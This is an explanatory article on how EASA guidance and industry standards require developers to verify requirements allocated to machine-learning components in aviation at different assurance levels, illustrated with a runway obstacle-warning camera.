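# Verifying the system requirements allocated to machine-learning components at higher assurance levels

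## Requirements, components and assurance levels in aviation safety

Verifying allocated requirements is a step in certifying aircraft and air traffic systems. The developer of a system assigns some of its requirements to a particular component and must then produce evidence that the component meets them. The more harm the component could do by failing, the stricter that evidence must be. Engineers have done this for decades with ordinary software and electronics. It has become difficult again because manufacturers want to install components that contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on example data rather than from a programmer's instructions.

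In Europe, the fullest account of the requirements for a machine-learning component is a Concept Paper from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (Issue 02, March 2024). It sets out numbered objectives for developers but is non-binding guidance. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to additional techniques and to uses with greater autonomy. A separate EASA proposal would lay down detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Industry has its own standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which a joint committee of the two standards bodies presented to the US Federal Aviation Administration in August 2025. The work programme of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of that committee, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

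### From the aircraft down to the item

Aviation engineers describe an aircraft in layers and pass requirements down from the top. The Air Current, an aerospace trade publication, defines a system as a level of design organised around functions, such as supplying electrical power, and an item as a piece of hardware or software that meets an established requirement.

A camera-based system that warns pilots of obstacles on the runway shows how engineers allocate requirements (the figures are illustrative). The aircraft-level function is to help the crew avoid hitting anything during take-off and landing. Engineers assign that function to the runway-warning system and specify that it must alert the crew to any object more than half a metre across, at a distance of 1,000 metres, within one second of the object entering the camera's view. No single part of the system can meet this requirement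 alone, so the engineers divide it. The camera has 0.1 seconds to deliver an image, the machine-learning component has 0.6 seconds to find the object, and the cockpit loudspeaker and display have 0.3 seconds to raise the alert. Assigning requirements to components in this way is called allocation, and a requirement assigned to a component is an allocated requirement.

The component itself consists of software that straightens and crops the image, a neural network that looks for objects in it, software that turns the network's raw scores into positions on the runway, and a processor that runs all three. Engineers can again divide the time limit, say into 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 seconds for the three steps, and anyone can trace each figure back to the original one-second limit. They can't divide the requirement to find obstacles in the same way. Most of it falls to the neural network as a whole, and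 they can't break it down further because nobody can write a requirement for each of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### The ML constituent

Existing standards make no provision for a requirement that can be traced only partway to the implementation. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, conventional certification assumes that engineers work from requirements, that people design software that others can understand and audit, and that source code can be traced to the functions that required it. With a trained model, engineering starts from data, the finished design is too complex for people to understand directly, and the machine produces the lowest level of the design. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) draw a similar contrast in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, writing that data essentially determine how a learned component behaves, while instructions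 determine how a classical one does.

Treating the neural network as an ordinary software item would bring it under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, which requires traceability that the network's developers could not provide. ARP4754, the standard for the system level above, handles requirements well but has no process for collecting training data or judging whether a model will work on new images. EASA therefore added a layer between system and item, called the ML constituent. An ML constituent is a bounded collection of hardware and software items that together support one function, with at least one item containing a trained model. The conventional processes for system development and safety apply down to the level of the constituent. Within it, the developer adds what EASA calls learning assurance, the activities that give confidence in a model through its data, training and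 testing.

The boundary includes the ordinary software that prepares the model's input and interprets its output. This matters in the camera example because a network trained on sharp images may well misjudge blurred ones, and a fault in the cropping software could cause the blur. The committee's draft also allows a second arrangement, in which the constituent is only part of a single item, such as when the network sits inside a larger program. "Between system and item" therefore describes EASA's arrangement and one of the two in the draft.

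### The conditions in which the requirement holds

A requirement to detect obstacles means little without specified conditions. EASA asks the developer to define an operational domain for the whole system, which is the set of conditions under which it should work as intended, such as the airports, weather and time of day. The operational design domain (ODD) of the ML constituent refines these conditions and adds some that matter only to the model, such as image brightness and contrast or blur from a vibrating camera.

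The system's operating ranges and those in the constituent's ODD need not match. The warning system might operate down to a visibility of 1,500 metres while the constituent's ODD ends at 3,000 metres, because the model performs too poorly below that. The developer then has to provide a way to detect when visibility is outside the ODD and a safe behaviour for when it is. In exceptional cases, a range in the ODD can be wider than the system's if the additional data improve the model. Ranges can also depend on one another. For example, a low sun might be acceptable only when the runway is dry.

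The ODD needs this much detail because developers also use it to decide which images to collect for training and testing. If they leave out wet runways, these will probably be missing from both collections, and the tests will not reveal the omission. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the car industry uses ODD to mean the conditions of the whole system, which EASA calls the operational domain.

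### Failure classes and assurance levels

The rigour this work requires depends on a safety assessment. It begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the aircraft's functions and identify the effects of losing each one or having it malfunction. They then classify these failures by severity. A minor failure adds slightly to the crew's work or causes passengers some discomfort. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or makes the crew noticeably less efficient, and may injure people. A hazardous failure may overload the crew so much that they cannot do their tasks accurately, or may seriously or fatally injure a small number of people on board. A catastrophic failure kills many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

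A single component can have failures that belong to different classes. If the runway camera stops working and the display shows that it has stopped, the pilots look out of the window as they do today, and the failure is probably minor. If it silently misses an obstacle, pilots who have come to rely on it may brake too late, which might count as major. A false alarm just before lift-off could be worse, because a crew that brakes hard at that speed may run off the end of the runway. Suppose the engineers class it as hazardous. The worst class determines the component's assurance level, so the engineers can either accept the stricter level or change the design so that the system suppresses its alerts at high speed. That change removes the hazard and leaves "major" as the worst case, but the suppression then becomes a safety requirement that somebody has to verify.

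For aircraft, the failure class sets the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A for a function whose failure could be catastrophic to E for one with no effect on safety. Engineers assign a level to each function and then to the items that carry it out. Air traffic management software has two scales, the assurance levels (AL) of ED-109A and the software assurance levels (SWAL) of ED-153. EASA aligns the three scales in the table it uses to grade its objectives. The left-hand column of the table below adds the aircraft failure classes.

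| Worst failure (aircraft) | DAL | AL | SWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 | 1 |
| Hazardous | B | 2 | – |
| Major | C | 3 | 2 |
| – | – | 4 | 3 |
| Minor | D | 5 | 4 |

The gaps arise because the scales have different numbers of steps, and levels in the same row are not always treated the same way. EASA says it will at first accept models trained on labelled examples only where the constituent contains no item at DAL A or B, AL 1 to 3, or SWAL 1 or 2. A DAL C item on an aircraft can therefore be accepted, while AL 3 and SWAL 2 items, which are in the same row, cannot. The SAE International and EUROCAE draft admits every level in that row but none higher. In conventional systems, engineers may sometimes give an item a lower level because an independent item backs it up. For now, EASA does not allow this for items inside an ML constituent, though two separate constituents in one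 system may still have different levels.

An assurance level is a grade of rigour in development, not a failure rate. It sets how much the developer has to do to find mistakes and, for some tasks, whether someone other than the author must do the checking. Numerical targets do exist for the failure classes. EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, puts the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure at around one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers work towards such figures with data on hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. Software fails because of mistakes already in it, and safety assessments do not ordinarily put a number on its reliability, so developing software to DAL A does not establish that it will fail only once in a billion hours.

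A learned component blurs this division. EASA wants the developer to choose performance measures that yield an empirical probability for each failure mode relevant to safety. If a model misses 3 obstacles in 1,000 test cases, that rate enters the assessment, whereas conventional software would contribute no such figure. The assurance level still depends on the severity of a miss, so a DAL C constituent would remain at DAL C even with a much better score.

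EASA's AI Levels are easily confused with assurance levels. They sort applications from Level 1 to Level 3 by how much authority the machine has, from assisting a person to acting on its own, and EASA treats this as largely independent of criticality. A Level 1 system that only displays information can still be safety-critical if pilots depend on it. Both the machine's authority and the system's criticality affect how much assurance work is needed. EASA (2026) told the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific that assurance should match both the safety risk and the reliance that people place on the system.

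### What the constituent has to satisfy

EASA's objective DA-02 sets out the minimum that a developer must document for the constituent, starting from the system requirements allocated to it. The right-hand column continues the camera example.

| Kind of requirement | Example for the runway camera |
|---|---|
| Safety (performance, reliability, resilience) | Miss no more than a stated share of objects over half a metre |
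| Information security | Accept images only from the aircraft's own camera |
| Functional | Report the position of each object on the runway |
| Operational | Flag images from outside the ODD and record them |
| Other non-functional | Allow for a second camera later |
| Interface | Send positions to the alerting unit in an agreed format |

The operational row covers monitoring the ODD and the constituent's performance, detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data, and recording data for later analysis.

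Design decisions create further requirements. Suppose the training team finds that the network is too slow on full-size images and decides to shrink every image to a width of 1,280 pixels. The software in the aircraft must then shrink its images in the same way. Engineers call this a derived requirement because it comes from a design decision rather than a higher-level requirement.

A derived requirement can undermine a safety requirement without anyone noticing. An object half a metre wide at 1,000 metres spans about 0.03 degrees. With a camera view 30 degrees wide, the object covers more than seven pixels in an image 8,000 pixels across, but little more than one in the shrunken image. Shrinking the image for speed has therefore made the original safety requirement impossible, or nearly impossible, to meet. To catch such cases, EASA requires the developer to pass every derived requirement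 back to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment, who examine which function it supports and which failure class it should have. Learned components produce many derived requirements, because they can arise from choices about data, model design and conversion to aircraft hardware.

### Verification, validation and the W-shaped process

Verification shows that a product meets its requirements, and validation shows that the requirements themselves are correct and complete. For example, a test could verify that the camera software shrinks every image to exactly 1,280 pixels, but validation is needed to show that 1,280 pixels is the right figure. A component can therefore pass verification even if its requirements are wrong. EASA wants both. For the ODD, it expects specialists in the system and in the constituent to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend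 on one another.

Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in another sense. They compare candidate models during training on one portion of the data, the validation set, and take the final measurement on a separate test set. The two vocabularies sometimes get mixed. For example, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) labels one step "learning process verification" in its diagram and "learning process validation" in the list that explains it.

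That diagram shows the W-shaped process, which EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean worked out in 2020 and which EASA's guidance now follows. Conventional development is drawn as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The process for a learned component has two Vs because the developer builds the component twice. In the first, the developer gathers and labels data, chooses a learning method, trains a model and measures its performance on test data kept apart from the training data. In the second, engineers convert the trained model into an inference model, the version that will run on the aircraft's hardware. They check that the conversion has not degraded the model's performance and that it runs within the available time and memory, and an independent check establishes that the team used suitable data throughout. The team often returns to earlier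 steps, for instance to collect more images after poor results. The outer ends of the W belong to conventional system development, with the requirements allocated to the component at the top left and their verification at the top right.

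## What the rules ask for at each assurance level

The W-shaped process ends with engineers verifying the requirements allocated to the component. EASA numbers this objective DA-10, where "DA" stands for development assurance. Its wording differs between two places in Issue 02 of the Concept Paper. In the body, it reads "Each of the captured AI/ML constituent requirements should be verified." In the table that grades every objective by assurance level, the developer must verify the "(sub)system requirements allocated to the AI/ML constituent".

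### Constituent requirements and allocated requirements

System engineers write the allocated requirements. The constituent's developer uses them to write the constituent's own requirements and adds derived ones, such as the rule that the software shrinks each image to 1,280 pixels. In the runway camera example, the system engineers require detection of any object more than half a metre across at 1,000 metres. The developer might restate this in terms a training team can use, such as detecting every object that covers at least five pixels.

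Under the body's wording, the developer verifies the five-pixel requirement and the shrinking rule. If a half-metre object covers only one pixel at 1,000 metres, the component could pass every five-pixel test and still fail the half-metre requirement. Under the table's wording, the developer verifies the half-metre requirement but could leave out the shrinking rule. If nobody tests that rule, a fault in it might surface only as unexplained misses.

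Other objectives close most of this gap. DA-07 requires the developer to validate the constituent's requirements, which should expose any incorrect restatement, and IMP-11, described below, adds design-driven requirements to the tests. A developer who verifies both sets of requirements satisfies either reading.

The mismatch looks like a leftover from editing. In Issue 01, from December 2021, EASA numbered the objective DA-05 and referred to allocated system requirements in both places. For Issue 02, it rewrote the body and the section heading but left the older phrase in the table.

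EASA accompanies most of its learning-assurance objectives with "anticipated means of compliance", a description of the evidence it expects to accept, but it gives none for DA-10. It treats DA-10 as verification of the constituent once it is fully integrated in the overall system, and considers that ordinary system practice, as set out in ARP4754B and its European equivalent ED-79B, already covers it. This is partly reasonable, because an engineer who feeds images to a finished warning system and times the alerts follows the same procedure whether a programmer or a training run produced the component. But such tests can include only a small number of runways and weather conditions, so DA-10 depends heavily on what the developer has already shown about the model.

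### How DA-10 differs from LM-10 and IMP-11

Two other objectives also ask for verification against requirements, at earlier stages of the W.

| Objective | What the developer verifies | Against which requirements |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | The trained model | Those for the learning process, plus any allocated ones that can be checked at this stage |
| IMP-11 | The inference model, inside the constituent | Those for the implementation, plus all the allocated ones |
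| DA-10 | The constituent, inside the complete system | The constituent's requirements (body) or the allocated ones (table) |

The runway camera may miss only a limited share of obstacles and must find each one within 0.6 seconds. Under LM-10, the training team can check the share of misses but not the time, because the training computers differ from the processor in the aircraft. Under IMP-11, engineers measure the time on the aircraft's processor and check the misses again, since converting the model may have changed its outputs. Under DA-10, they repeat both checks with the rest of the warning system in place. They might then find that the camera sometimes delivers several images at once, causing the component to fall behind.

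EASA recommends requirements-based testing for LM-10 but calls it necessary for IMP-11. This leaves a developer some room to argue for another method, such as a mathematical proof, on the trained model, but much less once the model is in its final form. For both objectives, the developer must also analyse whether the test or verification cases cover every requirement.

IMP-11 and DA-10 overlap. One of the two test environments for IMP-11 already connects the constituent to its sensors and neighbouring subsystems, and the tests cover all the allocated requirements. EASA does not say how much of that evidence counts towards DA-10. A developer would presumably reuse much of it and add only the evidence that requires the complete system.

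The three objectives separate more clearly when a developer reuses a model:

- **The same model on a new processor.** The LM-10 results stand, because the trained model has not changed. IMP-11 and DA-10 apply again.
- **The same model at a new airport.** All three apply again, because the operating conditions may differ.
- **A purchased model that comes already converted and verified on a platform.** LM-10 does not apply, but IMP-11 and DA-10 do.

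DA-10 remains applicable in every case of reuse that EASA works through.

For ordinary software, DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level ones, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. The developer must show that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which describes a machine-learning system designed for certification at DAL C, pairs the objectives of DO-178C with those in EASA's guidance. It matches this check to LM-10 combined with LM-09, under which the developer measures the model's performance on the test data. A network has no low-level requirements in the usual sense, so tests of the trained model replace a review of the detailed design.

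The same comparison found no EASA objective for tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones. It also identified a possible gap in that nothing required the developer to check that the model's test cases were correct. EASA published Issue 02 the following March. Its completeness check, LM-16, covers whether the verification procedures are correct, which addresses much of that concern.

### The three grades in the table

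EASA's table has five columns, one for each row of the comparison of scales given earlier. DAL E has no column. For each objective and column, EASA assigns one of three grades:

- **With independence.** The developer must satisfy the objective, and somebody other than the person who produced the result must verify it. For LM-10, an engineer who did not train the model might write the tests and judge the results.
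- **Required.** The developer must satisfy the objective but may let the same person do both.
- **At the applicant's discretion.** The developer decides whether to do it at all.

Discretion here means the developer does not have to ask anyone. EASA has a separate table for information security, in which the lowest grade is negotiated between the developer and the authority.

The main table also shows which AI Levels each objective applies to. For example, some objectives apply only when a person and a machine share decisions, so the developer of a runway warning system that only informs the crew could ignore them at any assurance level.

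The Concept Paper is guidance, so "must" is shorthand here. The paper can become binding on a particular project, however. EASA expects to handle the first applications through special conditions and Certification Review Items. It uses these documents to record how a given product has to show compliance, and it can refer to the Concept Paper in them.

### Whether the duty starts only at the higher levels

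Indirect evidence suggests that EASA does not limit verification of allocated requirements to DAL C and above. EASA prints the grades as symbols, and text-only copies of the Concept Paper lose the symbols but keep the spacing of each row. In some rows the spacing breaks partway across, apparently where filled cells end and blank ones begin.

Objective DM-11 in Issue 01 supports this reading of the layout. It was an independent check that the developer had used suitable data sets and that the model had reached its expected guarantees. EASA noted that it might request this step "only for higher-criticality levels", and the DM-11 row has a break in its spacing after DAL B. The row for verifying allocated requirements has no such break in any of the three editions below.

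| Edition | Number of the objective | Levels at which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 01 (2021) | DA-05 | Probably all five columns |
| Proposed Issue 02 | DA-07 | Probably all five columns |
| Issue 02 (2024) | DA-10 | Probably all five columns |
| NPA 2025-07 (2025) | Not given in EASA's summary | Not given in EASA's summary |
| Proposed Issue 03 (2026) | Not given in EASA's announcement | Not given in EASA's announcement |

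The DM-11 note may also be the source of the assumption. In Issue 01, the note appears directly above the section on allocated requirements, so a hurried reader could apply it to the wrong objective. EASA adds no such note to DA-05 in Issue 01 or to DA-10 in Issue 02.

Conventional software practice gives another reason to expect DA-10 to apply at DAL D. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) works through the DO-178C objectives for a learned component at level D and concludes that such a component can meet them. Level D omits some checks on implementation details that are impractical for a large model, but it still requires test coverage of the high-level requirements, which the paper proposes to achieve with traditional requirements-based testing. It would be odd for DA-10 to begin at DAL C, because a developer would then have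 to test conventional software at DAL D against its requirements but could skip the equivalent step for a neural network.

A reader can't tell "with independence" from "required" by the spacing of a row, so the spacing doesn't show the level at which DA-10 first requires a second person. A developer has to get that from the symbols in the printed table. How much work DA-10 involves at level D is also unclear. EASA leaves the method to ARP4754B, which grades its own activities by level, so the amount of work depends on what ARP4754B requires at level D. If it left most system verification at that level to negotiation, DA-10 could apply at DAL D and still require little.

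### Where EASA will accept a learned component

The grades at the top of the table are mostly theoretical for now, because EASA has set an initial limit on assurance levels. The limit is stricter for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data.

| Scale | Accepted with labelled training data | Accepted with unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| DAL | C and D | D |
| AL | 4 and 5 | 5 |
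| SWAL | 3 and 4 | 4 |

If DA-10 applies in all five columns, the duty covers every level in this table. If it applied only at the higher levels (DAL A to C and their equivalents), the overlap would shrink to DAL C, and air traffic systems would have no overlap because EASA excludes AL 3 and SWAL 2. In either case, DAL C is the only higher level at which a developer can currently expect to use the whole process.

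For the runway camera, suppressing alerts at high speed moved the constituent from DAL B to DAL C. This change determined whether the project could go ahead and how much work it would involve.

In Issue 02, EASA says the limit exists because operators have little experience with the guidance and because some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels still lack a means of compliance. In Issue 01, it had referred more generally to the state of knowledge about machine learning, which made it less clear what would have to change. EASA says it will revisit the limit as experience grows, but doesn't say when or how much experience it would require.

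Above DAL D, EASA wants a generalisation bound, a calculated limit on how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data, and the developer must check that bound against the test data. EASA expects this to be harder for a model that has learned from unlabelled data, and gives this as one reason for its stricter rule on unsupervised learning.

### Raising a component from DAL D to DAL C

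A component may need a higher assurance level than the one its developer worked to if the safety assessment changes. For example, a manufacturer might first sell the runway camera as a convenience. The crew always look out of the window, so a missed obstacle counts as minor and the constituent is at DAL D. Airlines then ask to rely on the camera in poor visibility. The safety engineers reclassify a silent miss as major, which puts the constituent at DAL C.

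EASA covers this case under the reuse of models. The developer begins with an impact assessment to establish which objectives the new level adds. Judging by the row spacing in Issue 02, it adds 28.

| Area | Objectives added | What the developer of the runway camera now has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | DA-06 | Describe how the network, the surrounding software and the processor fit together |
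| Data | DM-04, DM-05, DM-08 | Document how the team prepared the images, and confirm that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate |
| Training | LM-03, LM-04, LM-06 to LM-08 | Qualify the training tools where the evidence relies on them, give a generalisation bound, assess later changes to the model, and show that training is reproducible |
| Checks on the trained model | LM-11, LM-14, LM-16 | Analyse how sensitive training is to small changes, test the generalisation bound, and confirm that verification is complete |
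| Implementation | IMP-04 to IMP-07, IMP-12 | Show that conversion and the new hardware have not harmed the model, and confirm that verification is complete |
| Explanation and monitoring | EXP-01 to EXP-08, EXP-19 | Identify who needs explanations of the model, monitor its inputs, outputs and confidence, and warn the crew of unsafe conditions |
| Further protection | SRM-01, SRM-02 | Decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra safeguard, and provide one if so |

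DA-10, LM-10 and IMP-11 are not among the additions, since their rows have no break. The developer still can't simply carry over the old results, because EASA wants the existing records re-examined to see whether they satisfy the verification and integration objectives with the rigour of the new level. For example, a set of test images that was adequate when pilots always looked outside may contain too few taken in poor visibility.

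The developer can do some of the additional paperwork late. EASA allows reverse engineering to produce missing records, and an engineer could reconstruct a description of the image preparation from the program that performed it. Other evidence is harder to recover. If the team did not record the random starting values and the exact data used in the original training, it may have to train a new model to show that training is reproducible. It would then have to repeat the tests of the trained model and all the later work that depends on them. A manufacturer that expects its customers to rely more on a product over time therefore has good reason to keep DAL C records from the start.

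The components' ordinary software must also meet more objectives at higher levels. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), DO-178C has 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. The increase from D to C is by far the largest, and EASA's table also appears to add most of its objectives at DAL C.

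For air traffic software, EASA's example is a move from SWAL 4 to SWAL 3. This is a smaller step than the one from DAL D to DAL C, because the table places SWAL 3 in a column between those two levels. Only DA-06, SRM-01 and SRM-02 seem to become mandatory at SWAL 3. The other 25 objectives become mandatory at SWAL 2, where EASA does not yet accept learned components. An air traffic developer can therefore reach SWAL 3, the highest level currently open to it, without a generalisation bound or evidence of reproducible training, both of which an aircraft manufacturer needs at DAL C.

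### Rules and standards still in preparation

EASA is turning its guidance into rules under a project called RMT.0742. It planned first to develop general AI provisions for all of aviation, with accompanying guidance that draws on industry standards, and then to analyse what each domain needs in addition. Under the project's terms of reference, EASA may amend regulations on air traffic controllers' licences, aerodromes, ground equipment and drone traffic, among others.

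EASA opened consultation on Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described the notice as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for comments. The notice responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology. If so, objectives such as LM-10, which make sense only for a trained model, may end up in the supporting guidance or an industry standard instead of the rule.

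The numbering and grades of Issue 02 may not carry over to the proposal. EASA's slides show that the proposal keeps some of the ethics objectives unchanged and moves parts of others to human factors. EASA's summary of the notice gives its aims and legal basis, but not the assurance levels at which a developer would have to verify allocated requirements.

The second proposal, for the individual domains, had apparently not appeared by September 2026. EASA's paper for that month's conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities lists NPA 2025-07 among the agency's recent publications, but no successor.

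The same list includes Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026. EASA describes it as the last one planned under its current AI roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the responsible person may be elsewhere or not present. In its announcement, EASA mentions no change to the duty to verify allocated requirements or to the limit on assurance levels. Issue 02 remains the reference until EASA adopts a final version.

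The industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is also still a draft, due at the end of 2026. Its wider scope matters particularly for air traffic systems. If EASA recognised the standard but kept its own limit, developers at AL 3 and SWAL 2 would have an agreed method for verifying a learned component and no way to get the component approved in Europe.

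## Why the duty to verify depends on the assurance level

A developer at DAL D can apparently skip 28 of the objectives required at DAL C, but verifying the allocated requirements doesn't seem to be one of the 28. The general argument for requiring less at low levels is that effort should go where a failure would do the most harm. It is less clear whether that argument would justify dropping this step, which checks the component against what the aircraft needs from it.

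No regulator sets out the whole argument in one place, but it needs four premises:

1. Rigour should match the harm that a failure could do.
2. Nobody can give development errors a failure rate, so standards grade rigour by which objectives apply and how independently people check the work.
3. At low levels, evidence that the developer gathers anyway, such as tests of the model and of the complete system, finds the errors that matter.
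4. At those levels, a separate demonstration for each requirement would cost more than the remaining risk justifies.

Premises 1 and 2 lead to the conclusion that developers may do less verification, with fewer independent checkers, as the possible harm falls. The stronger conclusion that developers at low assurance levels may stop verifying requirements one by one depends on all four premises.

### Matching rigour to harm

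Few people dispute that verification should be more rigorous where a failure could do more harm. A manufacturer has a limited number of engineers, and the time they spend on the cabin reading lights takes time away from the brakes. A single standard for both would be either too lax for the brakes or so strict that nobody would bother to improve the lights.

Severity is still an incomplete measure of how much checking a component needs, because it doesn't account for how often failures happen. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one flight in 50, and each is a minor nuisance. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly five times a day, crews will deal with 100 false alarms a day. The system stays at DAL D, although pilots who hear that many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

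Severity also leaves out how likely the developer is to make a mistake. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose setting rigour by three attributes: the DO-178C level, the machine's autonomy on EASA's scale, and the complexity of the model. They put linear formulas in the lowest complexity class, decision trees in the middle and neural networks at the top. A complex model does no more harm than a simple one when it fails, but its mistakes are harder to find. If rigour depended on severity alone, a two-input formula and a network with millions of weights would get the same scrutiny.

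### Assumptions about the crew

The severity of a failure often depends on how people respond to it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes the worksheet used to classify severity. For each failure, engineers record the phase of flight and the effects on the aircraft, crew and occupants. They also consider whether the system would announce the failure and what the crew could do about it.

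A DAL D rating for the runway camera is appropriate only if pilots keep looking out of the window. A pilot who has flown 300 times with a camera that was always right may look less often, and the rating is then too low even though the camera hasn't changed. EASA warns that operators may trust an AI system's outputs too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

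Engineers can answer that every safety assessment includes assumptions about people, which they can check in service. Two of EASA's objectives provide for this. SA-02 covers the data the developer will need for a continuing safety assessment, and SA-03 covers the target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that should guarantee that the design assumptions hold. For the camera, the manufacturer could record how often pilots start braking before the alert sounds. If the share fell from 80% to 30% within a year, the "minor" classification would need to be reviewed.

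Such monitoring can detect the change only after it has begun, when the component is already flying with DAL D evidence. A more cautious approach is to give the crew no credit, as Paul and colleagues do for their hypothetical system, which they treat as potentially catastrophic whether or not a human can override it. But if every developer did this, many advisory systems would move to assurance levels where EASA does not yet accept learned components.

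### Errors that have no failure rate

Premise 2 relies on the fact that hardware wears out at measurable rates, whereas software mistakes are present from the start. To assign a failure rate to a programming mistake, an engineer would have to know which inputs trigger it and how often they occur, which is impossible if nobody has found the mistake.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to classify software by the harm it could do, assuming that it will fail. DO-178C varies the verification work by assurance level. According to the tables in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, developers must test code against low-level requirements at level C but not at level D. At levels A and B, somebody independent must verify that the code complies.

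This reasoning applies only partly to a learned component, because its developer can count its misses. But the count covers only some of the ways the component can be wrong. It leaves out conditions that the team forgot to photograph, and a fault in the cropping software that appears only after an airline replaces a camera. Those are development errors in the old sense. They still have no rate, and they can also make the measured rate wrong.

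*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) attempts to measure confidence while the system is running by computing how uncertain a stated safety property is at a given moment. The researchers worked with system integrators to apply the method to an aviation platform that used a deep neural network, aiming to inform the crew who supervised it. For the runway camera, the measured confidence might fall as fog thickens. But the measure depends on a mathematical model of the uncertainty, and the researchers note that this model must agree with the safety architecture and that its software must be correct. A mistake in the model or its software would again be a development error, which has no failure rate.

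So premise 2 holds for mistakes in development but not for the misses of a finished model, at least within the conditions that the test data represent. For those misses, a regulator could lower the permitted rate as severity rises, instead of only adding activities. This is also a reason to keep the duty to verify at low assurance levels, since without it a developer could measure the miss rate and never compare it with the allocated requirement.

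### What a DAL D analysis found

EASA's treatment of software tools gives Premise 3 some support. EASA accepts that a tool may need no qualification (a formal demonstration that people can rely on it) if its outputs are "fully and independently verified", so one piece of evidence can replace another. But the condition is demanding, and a developer at DAL D would have to show that ordinary model tests and system tests cover the allocated requirements equally well.

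The most detailed study of learned components at this level is the work of Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. They built and tested nothing, and their comparison of a neural network with the existing standards rests on these assumptions:

- The analysis covers only the learned component. The ordinary software around it follows DO-178C unchanged.
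- The network does not learn while in operation.
- Training takes place at system level, before the software process begins. Software engineers then receive a finished network.
- The finished network counts as a set of low-level requirements, because it consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can turn directly into code.

The last assumption matters most. Nobody can trace a network's weights to functions or review them like a written design. At level C, either problem would block a developer who relied on the traditional methods. Neither is an obstacle at level D, because DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at that level.

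DO-178C lists 43 verification objectives, nine of which apply at level D according to the tables in Dmitriev and colleagues' paper. The researchers set aside two of the nine. One concerns keeping software of different levels apart, which doesn't arise if everything is at level D. The other concerns parameter files, which hold values that change how a program behaves without changing its code. A network's weights look very much like such a file. If they counted as one, the developer would have to verify all the behaviour they produce. The researchers consider this impossible for a large network, so they don't treat the weights as a parameter file.

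Their conclusion that a network can meet level D therefore depends on how the developer classifies it. An authority that insisted on treating the weights as parameter data could reach the opposite conclusion about the same component. The analysis also shows only that a developer can comply with level D, not that the level D tests would find the errors that matter in a neural network. Testing that would take an experiment with known faults. The researchers rely on standards that other people wrote for conventional code to establish that level D is adequate.

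Moreover, their route to compliance keeps the tests against high-level requirements, which the stronger conclusion would remove. Those tests must cover both normal and abnormal conditions, and the same tables require them equally at every level from A to D. For conventional software, then, aviation varies the checks on detailed design by assurance level but keeps the tests against high-level requirements.

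### What general tests can miss

General tests can look reassuring even when a component fails one of its allocated requirements. Suppose the test images for the runway camera contain 10,000 obstacles, of which 200 are about half a metre across and close to 1,000 metres away. The network misses half of these and 1% of the rest:

| Obstacles in the test images | Number | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
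| Small and distant | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All others | 9,800 | 98 | 1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 198 | 2% |

A team that looks only at the overall detection rate will see that the network finds 98% of obstacles. But if the allocated requirement permits the network to miss at most 5% of half-metre objects at 1,000 metres, its actual miss rate of 50% for those objects is ten times the limit. Tests of the complete system may not reveal this failure. If only two of 40 trial runs involve a small, distant obstacle, there is a one-in-four chance that the network will detect both. To find the problem, somebody has to start from the requirement and pick out the cases it covers.

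EASA's table suggests another weakness in premise 3. Judging by the row spacing, EASA keeps the main tests of the model at DAL D, including performance on the test data, stability under small changes and robustness in adverse conditions. It drops several checks on those tests, such as confirming that the data sets are appropriate. The developer at DAL D therefore gathers much of the same evidence but has less reason to trust it. The general tests need more checking than this if they are to replace tests of individual requirements.

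Skipping such tests also removes more assurance from a learned component than from ordinary code. A programmer who writes an obstacle alarm has usually read the requirement. The figure of 1,000 metres may appear in the code, where a colleague who knows the system could notice if someone typed 100 instead. With a network, nobody connects the weights to the requirement. The training data reflect the requirement only indirectly, through the choice of images and labels, so developers have to examine the network's behaviour to find out whether it learned what they intended.

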